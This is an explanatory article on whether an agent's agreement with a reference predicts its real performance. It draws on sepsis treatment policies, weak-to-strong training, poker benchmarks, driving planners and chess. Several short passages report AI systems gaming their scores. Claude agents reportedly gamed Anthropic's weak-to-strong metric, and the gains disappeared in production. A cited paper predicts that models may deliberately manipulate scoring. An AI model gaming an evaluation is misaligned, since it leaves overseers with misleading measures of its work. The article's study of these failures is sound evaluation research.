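The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the system's policy was reliably better than that of clinicians. It also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

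Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had found problems with both kinds of evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, they trained a similar sepsis policy and examined the usual ways of evaluating it. Komorowski and Celi were co-authors.

One standard method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done:

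1. At each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would choose it.
2. Multiply these ratios over the patient's whole stay to get the patient's weight.
3. Average the patients' outcomes using these weights.

If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a patient whose clinicians depart from it even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, independently at each decision. Over 13 decisions, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data, about 1% of patients would get the recommended treatment every time (0.7¹³), and if clinicians chose it 50% of the time, about one in 8,000 would.

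Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and these were unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 decisions. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. With one version of the method, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who counted towards its score were those well enough to need neither treatment.

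The comparison of mortality with dose differences was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses and got a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to have the best results when doctors' doses match its recommendations.

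The learned policy was also unstable. The researchers grouped similar patient states before training, and when they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. An evaluator would learn very little about any of these policies by scoring it on agreement with another.

Recent studies also have too few usable patients. They often report an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give a similarly precise estimate. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), it was 2.46 out of 500 even for a model trained to imitate clinicians. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) found that widening a sepsis policy from the clinicians' most common treatment to their three most common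 increased the effective sample size tenfold. But this works by keeping the policy close to what clinicians already do, which limits how much better it can be.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by training a model to predict the outcomes of following the new policy. However, a predicted benefit of treatment can actually reflect the condition of the patients who received it. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied the method to a treatment policy for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, where importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21%. The new policy first appeared to beat the physicians, with *p* = 0.0002 in the most favourable version. The outcome score was based on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on the severity of the stroke. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that could be predicted from the patient's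 initial condition, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

How researchers prepare the records can also distort the evaluation. Many sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician, combine each four hours of events into a single step. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of this on simulated diabetes patients, where they could run each policy and see the result. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on records combined into two- or four-hour steps had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from records and found that only three had tested their policies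 prospectively on people.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Developers of language models want to train systems that may eventually know more than the people supervising them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a weak model as the supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then measured the performance gap recovered:

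(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it.

The students also copied some of the supervisors' errors. Their agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if they shared errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a student agrees with it on 80%. The student's accuracy could be as high as 80%, if it is right on every question the supervisor got right and half of the others. It could also be as low as 40%, if it copies every error and gets a third of the other questions wrong.

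Burns and colleagues then changed the training to encourage confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap and agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers caution that this may not hold with human supervisors, because models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human errors.

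Later work made the link between disagreement and improvement more precise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an inequality from earlier research:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*).

The misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels. With a teacher error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.12 and an *ε* of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. The inequality guarantees an improvement only when the misfit is larger than *ε*, so it guarantees none for a student that matches the labels perfectly.

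The most important factor is which of the supervisor's errors the student picks up. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a student may filter out some of a supervisor's errors and keep others, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which of the weak model's labels are trustworthy and trains the student only on those. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation holds the student to a weaker policy, so it trains the student on the difference between a better and a worse model instead. Shared errors may also be getting more common, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

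Measuring the performance gap directly requires correct answers, and developers can still overfit to the measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on weak-to-strong training methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days. Anthropic found that the agents had also gamed the score in unexpected ways. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

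### Reviewing the disagreements

Even without a complete set of correct answers, an evaluator can find out whether the agent or the reference is better by having experts judge a sample of the cases where the two disagree. Cases where they agree don't affect the comparison, since both are right or both are wrong.

In a 2025 study of an online urgent-care clinic, software from the company K Health made recommendations before 461 patients saw a physician. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that the software matched the physician's final decision in 56.8% of cases. An agreement score would count the other 43.2% against the software. But when other physicians reviewed the cases, they rated the software's advice better in 20.8% of them and the treating physician's better in 11.3% (HCPLive, 2025).

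But the reviewers knew which advice came from the software, and its tidy format would have revealed the source anyway. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* also notes that K Health was involved in the review and that nearly 60% of disagreements needed a third expert to settle them. The results exclude cases where the software wasn't confident enough to give advice, which Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* puts at 21%.

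A better review would work like this:

1. Record the reference's choices before anyone sees the agent's.
2. Draw a random sample of the disagreements.
3. Rewrite both choices in the same format and show them in random order, with the information available at the time of the decision.
4. Ask at least two experts to judge each pair independently. Let them answer that both choices are acceptable, that neither is, or that they can't tell.
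5. Ask the experts to guess which choice came from the agent. If they usually guess correctly, the review wasn't really blind.
6. Multiply the disagreement rate by the share of sampled cases the agent won minus the share the reference won.

The experts should preferably come from somewhere other than the institution that supplied the reference, so that they don't share its habits.

Suppose an agent disagrees with clinicians in 20% of 5,000 cases, and experts review 200 of those disagreements. They prefer the agent's choice in 90 cases and the clinician's in 60, accept both in 30 and reject both in 20. Across all cases, the agent's estimated advantage is 0.20 × (0.45 − 0.30), or 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points.

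To estimate how often the agent and the clinicians are each right, the evaluator also needs to review some of the cases where they agree. If experts reject the shared choice in 10% of those, the agent is right in 84% of all cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) and the clinicians in 81%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise against rechecking only the disagreements for this purpose. In this example, assuming that every agreement was correct would have raised the estimates to 92% and 89%.

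## Checking that agreement predicts performance

Expert reviews can show whether the agent or the reference chose better in particular cases. An evaluator who can run a few agents on the real task can also check whether those that agree more with the reference perform better.

### How to test the score

1. Collect agents that have both an agreement score and a result on the real task, such as winnings or completed drives. Both numbers must come from the same version of the agent.
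2. Rank the agents by each score and compare the rankings.
3. Repeat the comparison within each family of agents, such as successive versions of one model, and across families.
4. Estimate how much the rankings could change by chance.
5. Calculate how much performance a developer would lose by choosing the agent with the highest agreement.

A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, *n* is the number of agents and there are no ties, it is

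*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's *τ* measures how similarly agreement and performance rank the agents. It is the share of pairs of agents that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, where developers usually choose. Suppose a score ranks eight agents perfectly except that it swaps the best two. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 1 − 12/504, or about 0.98, but a developer who relies on the score picks the second-best agent.

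Calculating *ρ* across different model families can also mislead. Suppose three versions of model X agree with the reference on 60%, 65% and 70% of decisions and win 1, 2 and 3 chips per hand. Three versions of model Y agree on 50%, 55% and 62% and win 4, 5 and 6 chips. Within each family *ρ* is 1, but across all six agents it is −0.26. A developer could use this score to tell whether X is improving, but not to choose between X and Y.

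### Three versions of one poker model

Zhuang and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for PokerBench, their test of agreement with a poker solver, but with very few agents. They trained Llama-3 8B on 110,000 solver-labelled situations separate from the test and saved versions after 800, 1,600 and 5,000 training steps. Each pair of versions then played 50,000 hands against each other.

| Match | Agreement on the type of action | Winner's profit, in big blinds per 100 hands |
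|---|---|---|
| 1,600 steps against 800 | 69.6% against 61.3% | 35.0 |
| 5,000 steps against 1,600 | 80.6% against 69.6% | 24.8 |
| 5,000 steps against 800 | 80.6% against 61.3% | 50.9 |

The version with the higher score won every match by a large margin. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues describe a profit of 5 to 9 big blinds as exceptional. Luck with the cards is unlikely to explain the results. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, the 95% margin of error after 50,000 hands is about 9 big blinds per hundred hands.

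This is still weak evidence for the benchmark. Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to performance would rank them correctly one time in six. The three agents are also the same model at different stages of training, and anything that improved during training could have raised both their scores and their winnings.

The only comparison between different models gave the opposite result. GPT-4 agreed with the solver in 65.5% of situations, compared with 80.6% for the best Llama version, but beat it by 22.2 big blinds per hundred hands. The researchers stopped after 1,000 hands to limit costs. With the same standard deviation as before, the margin of error would be about 62 big blinds per hundred hands, so GPT-4 may have been lucky. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to give a reliable size for the win, and they looked at how the two models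 played instead.

Llama did better in hands that ended before the first shared cards appeared, where it raised more often, as the solver recommends. GPT-4 made most of its profit in hands that ended after three or four shared cards. One reason was the donk bet. The player who raised last before the shared cards appear normally has the stronger range of hands, so an opponent who acts first usually checks. In a donk bet, that opponent bets instead. GPT-4 had the chance to make a donk bet in 60 hands. It made one in 15 and won all 15.

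Zhuang and colleagues consider these donk bets losing plays against an opponent who responds properly. Llama responded badly, probably because it had hardly seen any. Its training data was based on both players following the solver's strategy, which rarely includes donk bets. As with the side state in the toll-road game, an opponent could force this situation, but the reference seldom reached it. Llama was also generally too passive. After three or four shared cards, it bet or raised 0.31 times per betting round, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4, and it folded more than the solver would.

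The researchers reply that the match measures how well a model does against an imperfect opponent, while the benchmark is meant to measure how well it would do against an equilibrium strategy. They argue that a model needs a high benchmark score to keep its losses small against such a strategy, because any near-equilibrium player must agree with the solver in these situations. Kuhn poker is a counterexample to the general argument, because one equilibrium always opens by betting with a king and another never does. The reply would be more convincing if Zhuang and colleagues had also played both models against a solver.

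The matches also had two players, while the benchmark is based on six-player poker. The evidence therefore gives some support for using PokerBench to track one model's progress during training, but very little for using it to choose between models.

### Eight driving systems

In a larger comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 15 driving systems, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores single four-second plans. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. The Bench2Drive driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations.

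| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs are ranked in opposite orders, which gives a *τ* of 0.79. Plain distance from the recorded path did much worse. Its correlation with the driving score across seven systems was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect because a smaller distance is better.

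However, the top two systems are one of the three reversed pairs. A developer who chose DriveSuprim for its NAVSIM score would give up 6 points of driving score and 10 percentage points of clean routes. The other two reversals involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. All three reversals are among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, and the correlation for those five alone is only 0.60. Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from correctly ranking the three weakest systems, which nobody would be choosing between.

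Chance could have raised or lowered the correlation. Wang and colleagues report that one model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, nearly as much as the gap between the top two systems, and most of the published results come from single runs. With eight systems, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and even that assumes the systems are a random sample.

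Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the NAVSIM score separately. Progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, staying on the drivable area 0.71, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, and with so little variation, the low correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. The results also depend heavily on SafeDrive, the best system at avoiding collisions. Without it, the correlation for collisions rises to 0.67 and the one for progress to 0.89.

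The paper attributes SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as driving too slowly. But it also explains that Bench2Drive's scoring has two versions, and that the one used for these eight results reports slow driving separately. Caution may still have hurt SafeDrive in other ways, such as making it run out of time, but these results don't show that.

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler score that multiplies the scores for collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area and progress. It matches the full score's correlation of 0.90, but so do several other formulas they tried, including the sum of the drivable-area and progress scores, which ignores collisions. Eight systems are too few to show which formula is best, and a formula chosen for these eight would need testing on new ones.

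The systems also differ in their network designs, sensors and training data, so the comparison is only across families. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different designs. A developer comparing versions of one system can't assume that the 0.90 applies.

### A planner that can't see traffic

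Before calculating any correlation, an evaluator should check that the scoring software works, for example by including an agent that ought to come last. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with version 2.2 of NAVSIM in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*. Their test planner, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. When they installed the software as documented, Ignore-All scored 79.6, ahead of the recorded human drivers at 74.0 and a rule-based planner at 67.1.

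The cause was an unstable calculation of the car's speed, which sent simulated cars kilometres off the road. NAVSIM does not penalise an agent for breaking certain rules if the human driver broke them too. The error had also sent the human's simulated car off the road, so almost every agent escaped penalties for leaving the road, driving the wrong way or failing to keep its lane. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human drivers scored 88.9, the rule-based planner 86.2 and Ignore-All 13.3. The fault depended on which versions of common numerical software were installed, so two laboratories could have run the same benchmark and got opposite rankings.

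Their second test planner followed the intended route but also could not detect traffic. With the faulty setup, it beat the human drivers by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 6.2). The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 136 recorded drives, not the 12,146 individual scenes. Scenes from one drive resemble each other, so treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. Evaluators of poker or software agents can likewise resample whole games or tasks.

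### Four ways a score fails under pressure

A score that passes these checks may still stop predicting performance once developers train agents to raise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Any imperfect score is partly error, so choosing the agent with the highest score also selects for error, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. Suppose an agent's agreement score is its skill plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the mean is 70 for skill and zero for error. An agent that scores 80 then has an expected skill of 75. If the reference is a doctor, some of the error may come from the agent happening to share the doctor's mistakes.

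Choosing the top scorer is still sensible in this example, because a higher score always means higher expected skill. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme skill, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. For instance, a few weak agents that have memorised the test answers may fill the top of the table.

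An extremal failure occurs when pushing the score very high breaks its usual relationship with performance. A beginner at Kuhn poker who moves closer to the reference stops making blunders such as folding a king. But an agent trained until its top-1 agreement is perfect may also stop bluffing, as agent A did, and become easy to exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to foresee than the regressional kind because the change in behaviour can be sudden.

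A **causal** failure occurs when a developer raises the score in a way that has no effect on the goal. Strong poker models tend to match the solver's bet sizes because they choose bets that suit the situation. A developer could also raise exact-match agreement by rounding every bet to the nearest size the solver allows, but this would do little for the model's winnings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with written answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

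**Adversarial.** Someone with different goals may exploit the score. PokerBench's situations are public, so a company that wanted to advertise a high score could train its model on the answers. The agent can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, but predicted that later ones might. Claude agents have since gamed Anthropic's weak-to-strong score.

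### Solving the small game too well

Poker researchers have measured with unusual precision what happens when a program optimises a proxy. Texas hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they solved abstractions of it and played the resulting strategies in the full game. They expected a more detailed abstraction to give a less exploitable strategy.

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a more detailed abstraction of a game can produce a more exploitable strategy. The paper used Leduc poker, which is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In one abstraction, neither player could tell a jack from a queen when choosing the first bets, and the resulting strategy lost up to 0.54 chips per hand more than perfect play. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the loss rose to 0.72 chips. Even the least exploitable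 equilibrium of the more detailed game was almost as bad, so the result wasn't just due to which equilibrium the solver found. Allowing more bet sizes could have the same effect. In a version of the game without fixed bets, exploitability rose from 0.24 to 0.37 chips per hand when both players could bet the size of the pot as well as all their chips.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. You choose A or B, and your opponent replies with C or D. The table gives your winnings.

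| | Opponent replies C | Opponent replies D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 8 | 0 |
| You choose B | 5 | 6 |

The equilibrium strategy chooses B eight times out of nine and guarantees an average of 5.33. Suppose a small version of the game allows only B and C. Its solution is B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. A more detailed version also allows A, but still not D. Its solution is A, which scores 8 against C while B scores 5. A guarantees nothing in the full game, because the opponent can reply with D.

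Waugh and colleagues expected such cases to be common in larger games too. In 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, presented a way to measure exploitability in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. But in that game, more detailed abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with each of four methods of grouping hands.

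But they also found that as a solver kept running, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though the strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstraction. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, measured this effect in two abstractions of about the same size and introduced a remedy called CFR-BR. Ordinary CFR restricts both players to the abstraction, while CFR-BR restricts only the agent. The opponent can use the full game and, after the early part of each hand, plays a best response to the agent's current strategy. The agent therefore learns to reduce its losses in the full game rather than in the abstraction. The table gives exploitability in the full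 game, in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Abstraction | CFR at its lowest point | CFR at the end | CFR-BR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands, with earlier groups remembered | 27.7 | 30.5 | 9.3 |
| 9,000 groups of hands, with earlier groups forgotten | 24.1 | 28.9 | 6.1 |

Stopping CFR at the right moment would have reduced exploitability by about 3 to 5 big blinds, while replacing the simplified opponent reduced it by more than 20. In a much larger abstraction, CFR-BR reached an exploitability of 4.1, compared with 10.4 for the competition program that had used CFR with the same abstraction.

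CFR-BR's strategies nevertheless lost to the CFR strategies from the same abstraction by about 2 to 3 big blinds per hundred hands. They also lost more to that competition program than the CFR strategies did. A developer who wants to win a tournament against fixed programs might therefore prefer the more exploitable strategy. In the 2010 competition, the program PULPO won the event that rewarded total winnings, although a perfect opponent could have beaten it by 39.9 big blinds per hundred hands. A perfect opponent could have won only 13.5 from the least exploitable entry that the 2011 study measured.

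The exact probabilities in an abstraction's equilibrium can also result from overfitting. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) replaced each mixed choice with its most likely action in 1.5 million random games with four actions per player, using abstractions that left out one action for each player. Against an equilibrium strategy for the full game, the change improved the result in 17% of games, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. An agent that copies such a solver's probabilities exactly may therefore score higher on agreement but play slightly worse than one that simplifies them. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, the reference solves the full game, and agent A became exploitable when it dropped its mixed choices.

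### Driving planners trained on their own score

Developers of driving planners now often train a planner to imitate human drives, then use reinforcement learning to raise its NAVSIM score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared planners before and after this second stage. The results for three of these planners are below. For DiffusionDrive, they compared two released versions. Jitter measures how much the planned direction wobbles, so lower is better.

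| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving in the right direction | Lane keeping | Jitter, in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller model) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 99.3 → 98.2 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 99.4 → 98.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 96.7 → 98.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive scored higher but got worse on the other three measures. NoRD improved on all of them. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve by driving better. It also chooses only from a fixed set of paths based on human driving.

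The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score measures, except that one plan in each pair went against traffic. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, but the average difference in score was only 0.002 points out of 100. This omission mattered less while planners only imitated people, who seldom drive on the wrong side of the road, but training planners on the score removed that protection.

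The score includes comfort but hardly detects jitter. NAVSIM simulates a controller that follows the plan, and the controller smooths out much of the jitter before the software checks comfort. Plans then pass if they stay within fixed limits, which 99.86% did. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed 70–74% of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 1 point. A different controller might follow the plan more closely and pass more of the jitter on to the car. In closed-loop tests, some of the gains from training turned into losses when the researchers changed how the simulator carried out the plans.

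Training on a score doesn't always make driving worse. NAVSIM's extended score, which includes direction and lane keeping, also rose for all three planners in the table, although DiffusionDrive's gain was too small to be statistically clear. In another simulator, nuPlan, reinforcement learning improved a planner's closed-loop score and helped it stay on the road, but made its driving slightly jerkier.

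### When to stop and what to hold back

A developer who trains on agreement should regularly test the agent on the real task and keep the version that does best there, even if a later version agrees more with the reference. Small drops can be due to chance. If a 50,000-hand match has a margin of error of 9 big blinds per hundred hands, a drop of 3 isn't a good reason to stop training. A drop that persists over two or three tests while agreement keeps rising is a better reason. If the developer knows what the score leaves out, changing the training goal may help far more than stopping early, as it did with CFR-BR.

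The situations used to choose a version of an agent must be separate from those used for training. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the first version of NAVSIM has no standard set for this purpose, so developers have to take one from the training data. The paper recommends publishing the list of scenes and keeping all scenes from a recorded drive on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a planner could score well by remembering a street from a moment earlier in the same drive.

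Choosing a version by its results on a test also tunes the agent to that test, even if the agent never trains on it. Gao and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why driving models pass more turns on the simulators their developers use. Two of the models were not trained on the scenes in HUGSIM, but their developers had reported results on it and may have picked the versions that scored well there. No published model passed more than 41% of turns on Odyssey, which none of the developers had used. Developers therefore need a final test that they haven't used to train the agent or choose the version, and they should run it only after their choice is final.

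An evaluator should also recalculate the correlation between agreement and performance using agents trained on the score. Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 comes from eight published systems, and later systems may have learned to raise the NAVSIM score in ways that these eight had not. The new comparison should include some measures that the score ignores, as Zhu and colleagues did with driving direction, because those are the most likely to get worse unnoticed.

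## Measuring what disagreements cost

Most agreement scores count a harmless disagreement and a disastrous one the same way. If the reference can estimate the value of each action, an evaluator can measure how much the agent's choices lose instead of how often they match. Let *v*(*x*) be the expected result after action *x*, by the reference's estimate, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the agent takes it. The value loss in a situation is

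max *v*(*x*) − Σ *q*(*x*) *v*(*x*),

which is the value of the best action minus the average value of the agent's choice.

Suppose two poker agents face the same 100 decisions. Agent H disagrees with the solver ten times and loses 0.01 big blinds each time. Agent J disagrees once and loses 5 big blinds. The agreement score is 90% for H and 99% for J, but H has lost 0.1 big blinds in total and J has lost 50 times as much.

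Ranking agents by value loss can also reverse their ranking by total variation distance. In the earlier example where the reference called or raised but never folded, agent D was closer to the reference than agent E, although D folded 10% of the time. If calling and raising are both worth two big blinds and folding is worth nothing, D's value loss is 0.2 big blinds and E's is zero.

If the reference plays perfectly and its values are exact, the losses over a whole run add up to the gap between the agent's average result and the reference's. Suppose perfect play earns 60 points on average. If the agent makes one mistake that loses 5 points and another that loses 3, it earns 52 on average. This holds only when the losses are measured in states the agent reaches itself, because losses measured in recorded states leave out whatever happens after the agent departs from the recording.

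### Values that assume the reference plays on

An action's value depends on what happens next, and *v*(*x*) is normally calculated as if the reference made all the later decisions. The reference's errors can therefore affect the score even when the agent makes none.

Suppose a safe chess move gives a 50% chance of winning. A sharper move gives a 90% chance to a player who finds the right follow-up and 30% to one who doesn't. If the reference would miss the follow-up, its value for the sharp move is 30%, so an agent that plays the move gets a value loss of 20 percentage points, even if it would find the follow-up and has therefore gained 40. Playing the follow-up later doesn't cancel the recorded loss, because value loss is never negative.

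### Centipawns, puzzles and playing strength

Chess programs can evaluate any position, which makes value loss easy to calculate. They usually give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's average centipawn loss is the average difference between the program's evaluations of its best move and the move played. Three moves that lose 0, 10 and 110 centipawns have an average loss of 40.

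But a centipawn matters more in a close game. To convert centipawns into chances of winning, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a standard formula:

win % = 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Losing 100 centipawns in an equal position reduces the chance of winning from 50% to 41%. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss reduces it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. Average centipawn loss treats the two mistakes as equal.

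Ruoss and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Stockfish without searching ahead. Three small networks learned from the same million games. One learned to predict the value of every legal move, another the value of a position, and the third the move Stockfish would choose, which is behavioural cloning. The table shows how often each network chose Stockfish's move, how many puzzles it solved, and its Elo rating relative to the behavioural cloning network.

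| What the network predicts | Moves matching Stockfish | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 |
| Stockfish's move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order, but move agreement understates how much they differ. The network that predicts position values matched Stockfish only 1.8 percentage points more often than the cloned one, yet its Elo rating was 257 points higher, which implies a score of about 81% in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning did worse because its training data contained only the best move, without the values of the alternatives. Without those values, a cloned network has no direct way to learn which of its mistakes are serious.

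Puzzle scores and playing strength sometimes rank programs differently. Ruoss and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole winning sequence. They also ran a tournament that included larger networks, AlphaZero (DeepMind's self-taught chess program) and Leela.

| Program | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |
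| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero with search | 95.6% | 2470 |

The smallest network solved about as many puzzles as Leela's but was 267 Elo points weaker. The 136-million-parameter network solved many more puzzles than Leela's but was still rated slightly lower, probably because puzzles use positions where one line of play is far better than the rest, while games also include many quieter decisions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Leela and AlphaZero receive the history of the game and the other networks don't.

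A measure can also give too much weight to moves nobody would play. Ruoss and colleagues used Kendall's *τ* to measure how well each network's ranking of all the legal moves matched Stockfish's. Ranking the worst moves in the right order raises *τ* but doesn't help a network win games. The cloned network scored 0.116. A network with a different design scored 0.171, although it chose Stockfish's move only 37.6% of the time and solved 17.3% of the puzzles.

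*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gives credit for any of Stockfish's top few moves, which is fairer than exact matching when the best moves are nearly equal. But when only one move avoids defeat, this method also gives credit for the second-best move, which is a blunder. Value loss measures how much worse the chosen move is than the best one, so it penalizes the blunder heavily and a nearly equal move only slightly.

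Stockfish's own errors still affect the values. To label the training data, Ruoss and colleagues gave it 50 milliseconds for each legal move, including moves it would normally discard at once. Its tournament rating was 2711 under that setup, but 2935 when it could divide roughly the same total time freely among moves. The weaker version's values could therefore count the stronger version's best moves as losses. Stockfish is still a sensible reference for chess, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

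Values calculated as if the reference will finish the game can also be misleading. Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced win a value of 100%. Their networks, which had no memory of earlier moves, sometimes switched back and forth between winning plans and drew or even lost. Many of those moves lost no value by the reference's measure, because Stockfish would have won from any of the resulting positions. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once the game was practically won.

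### Playing against the reference

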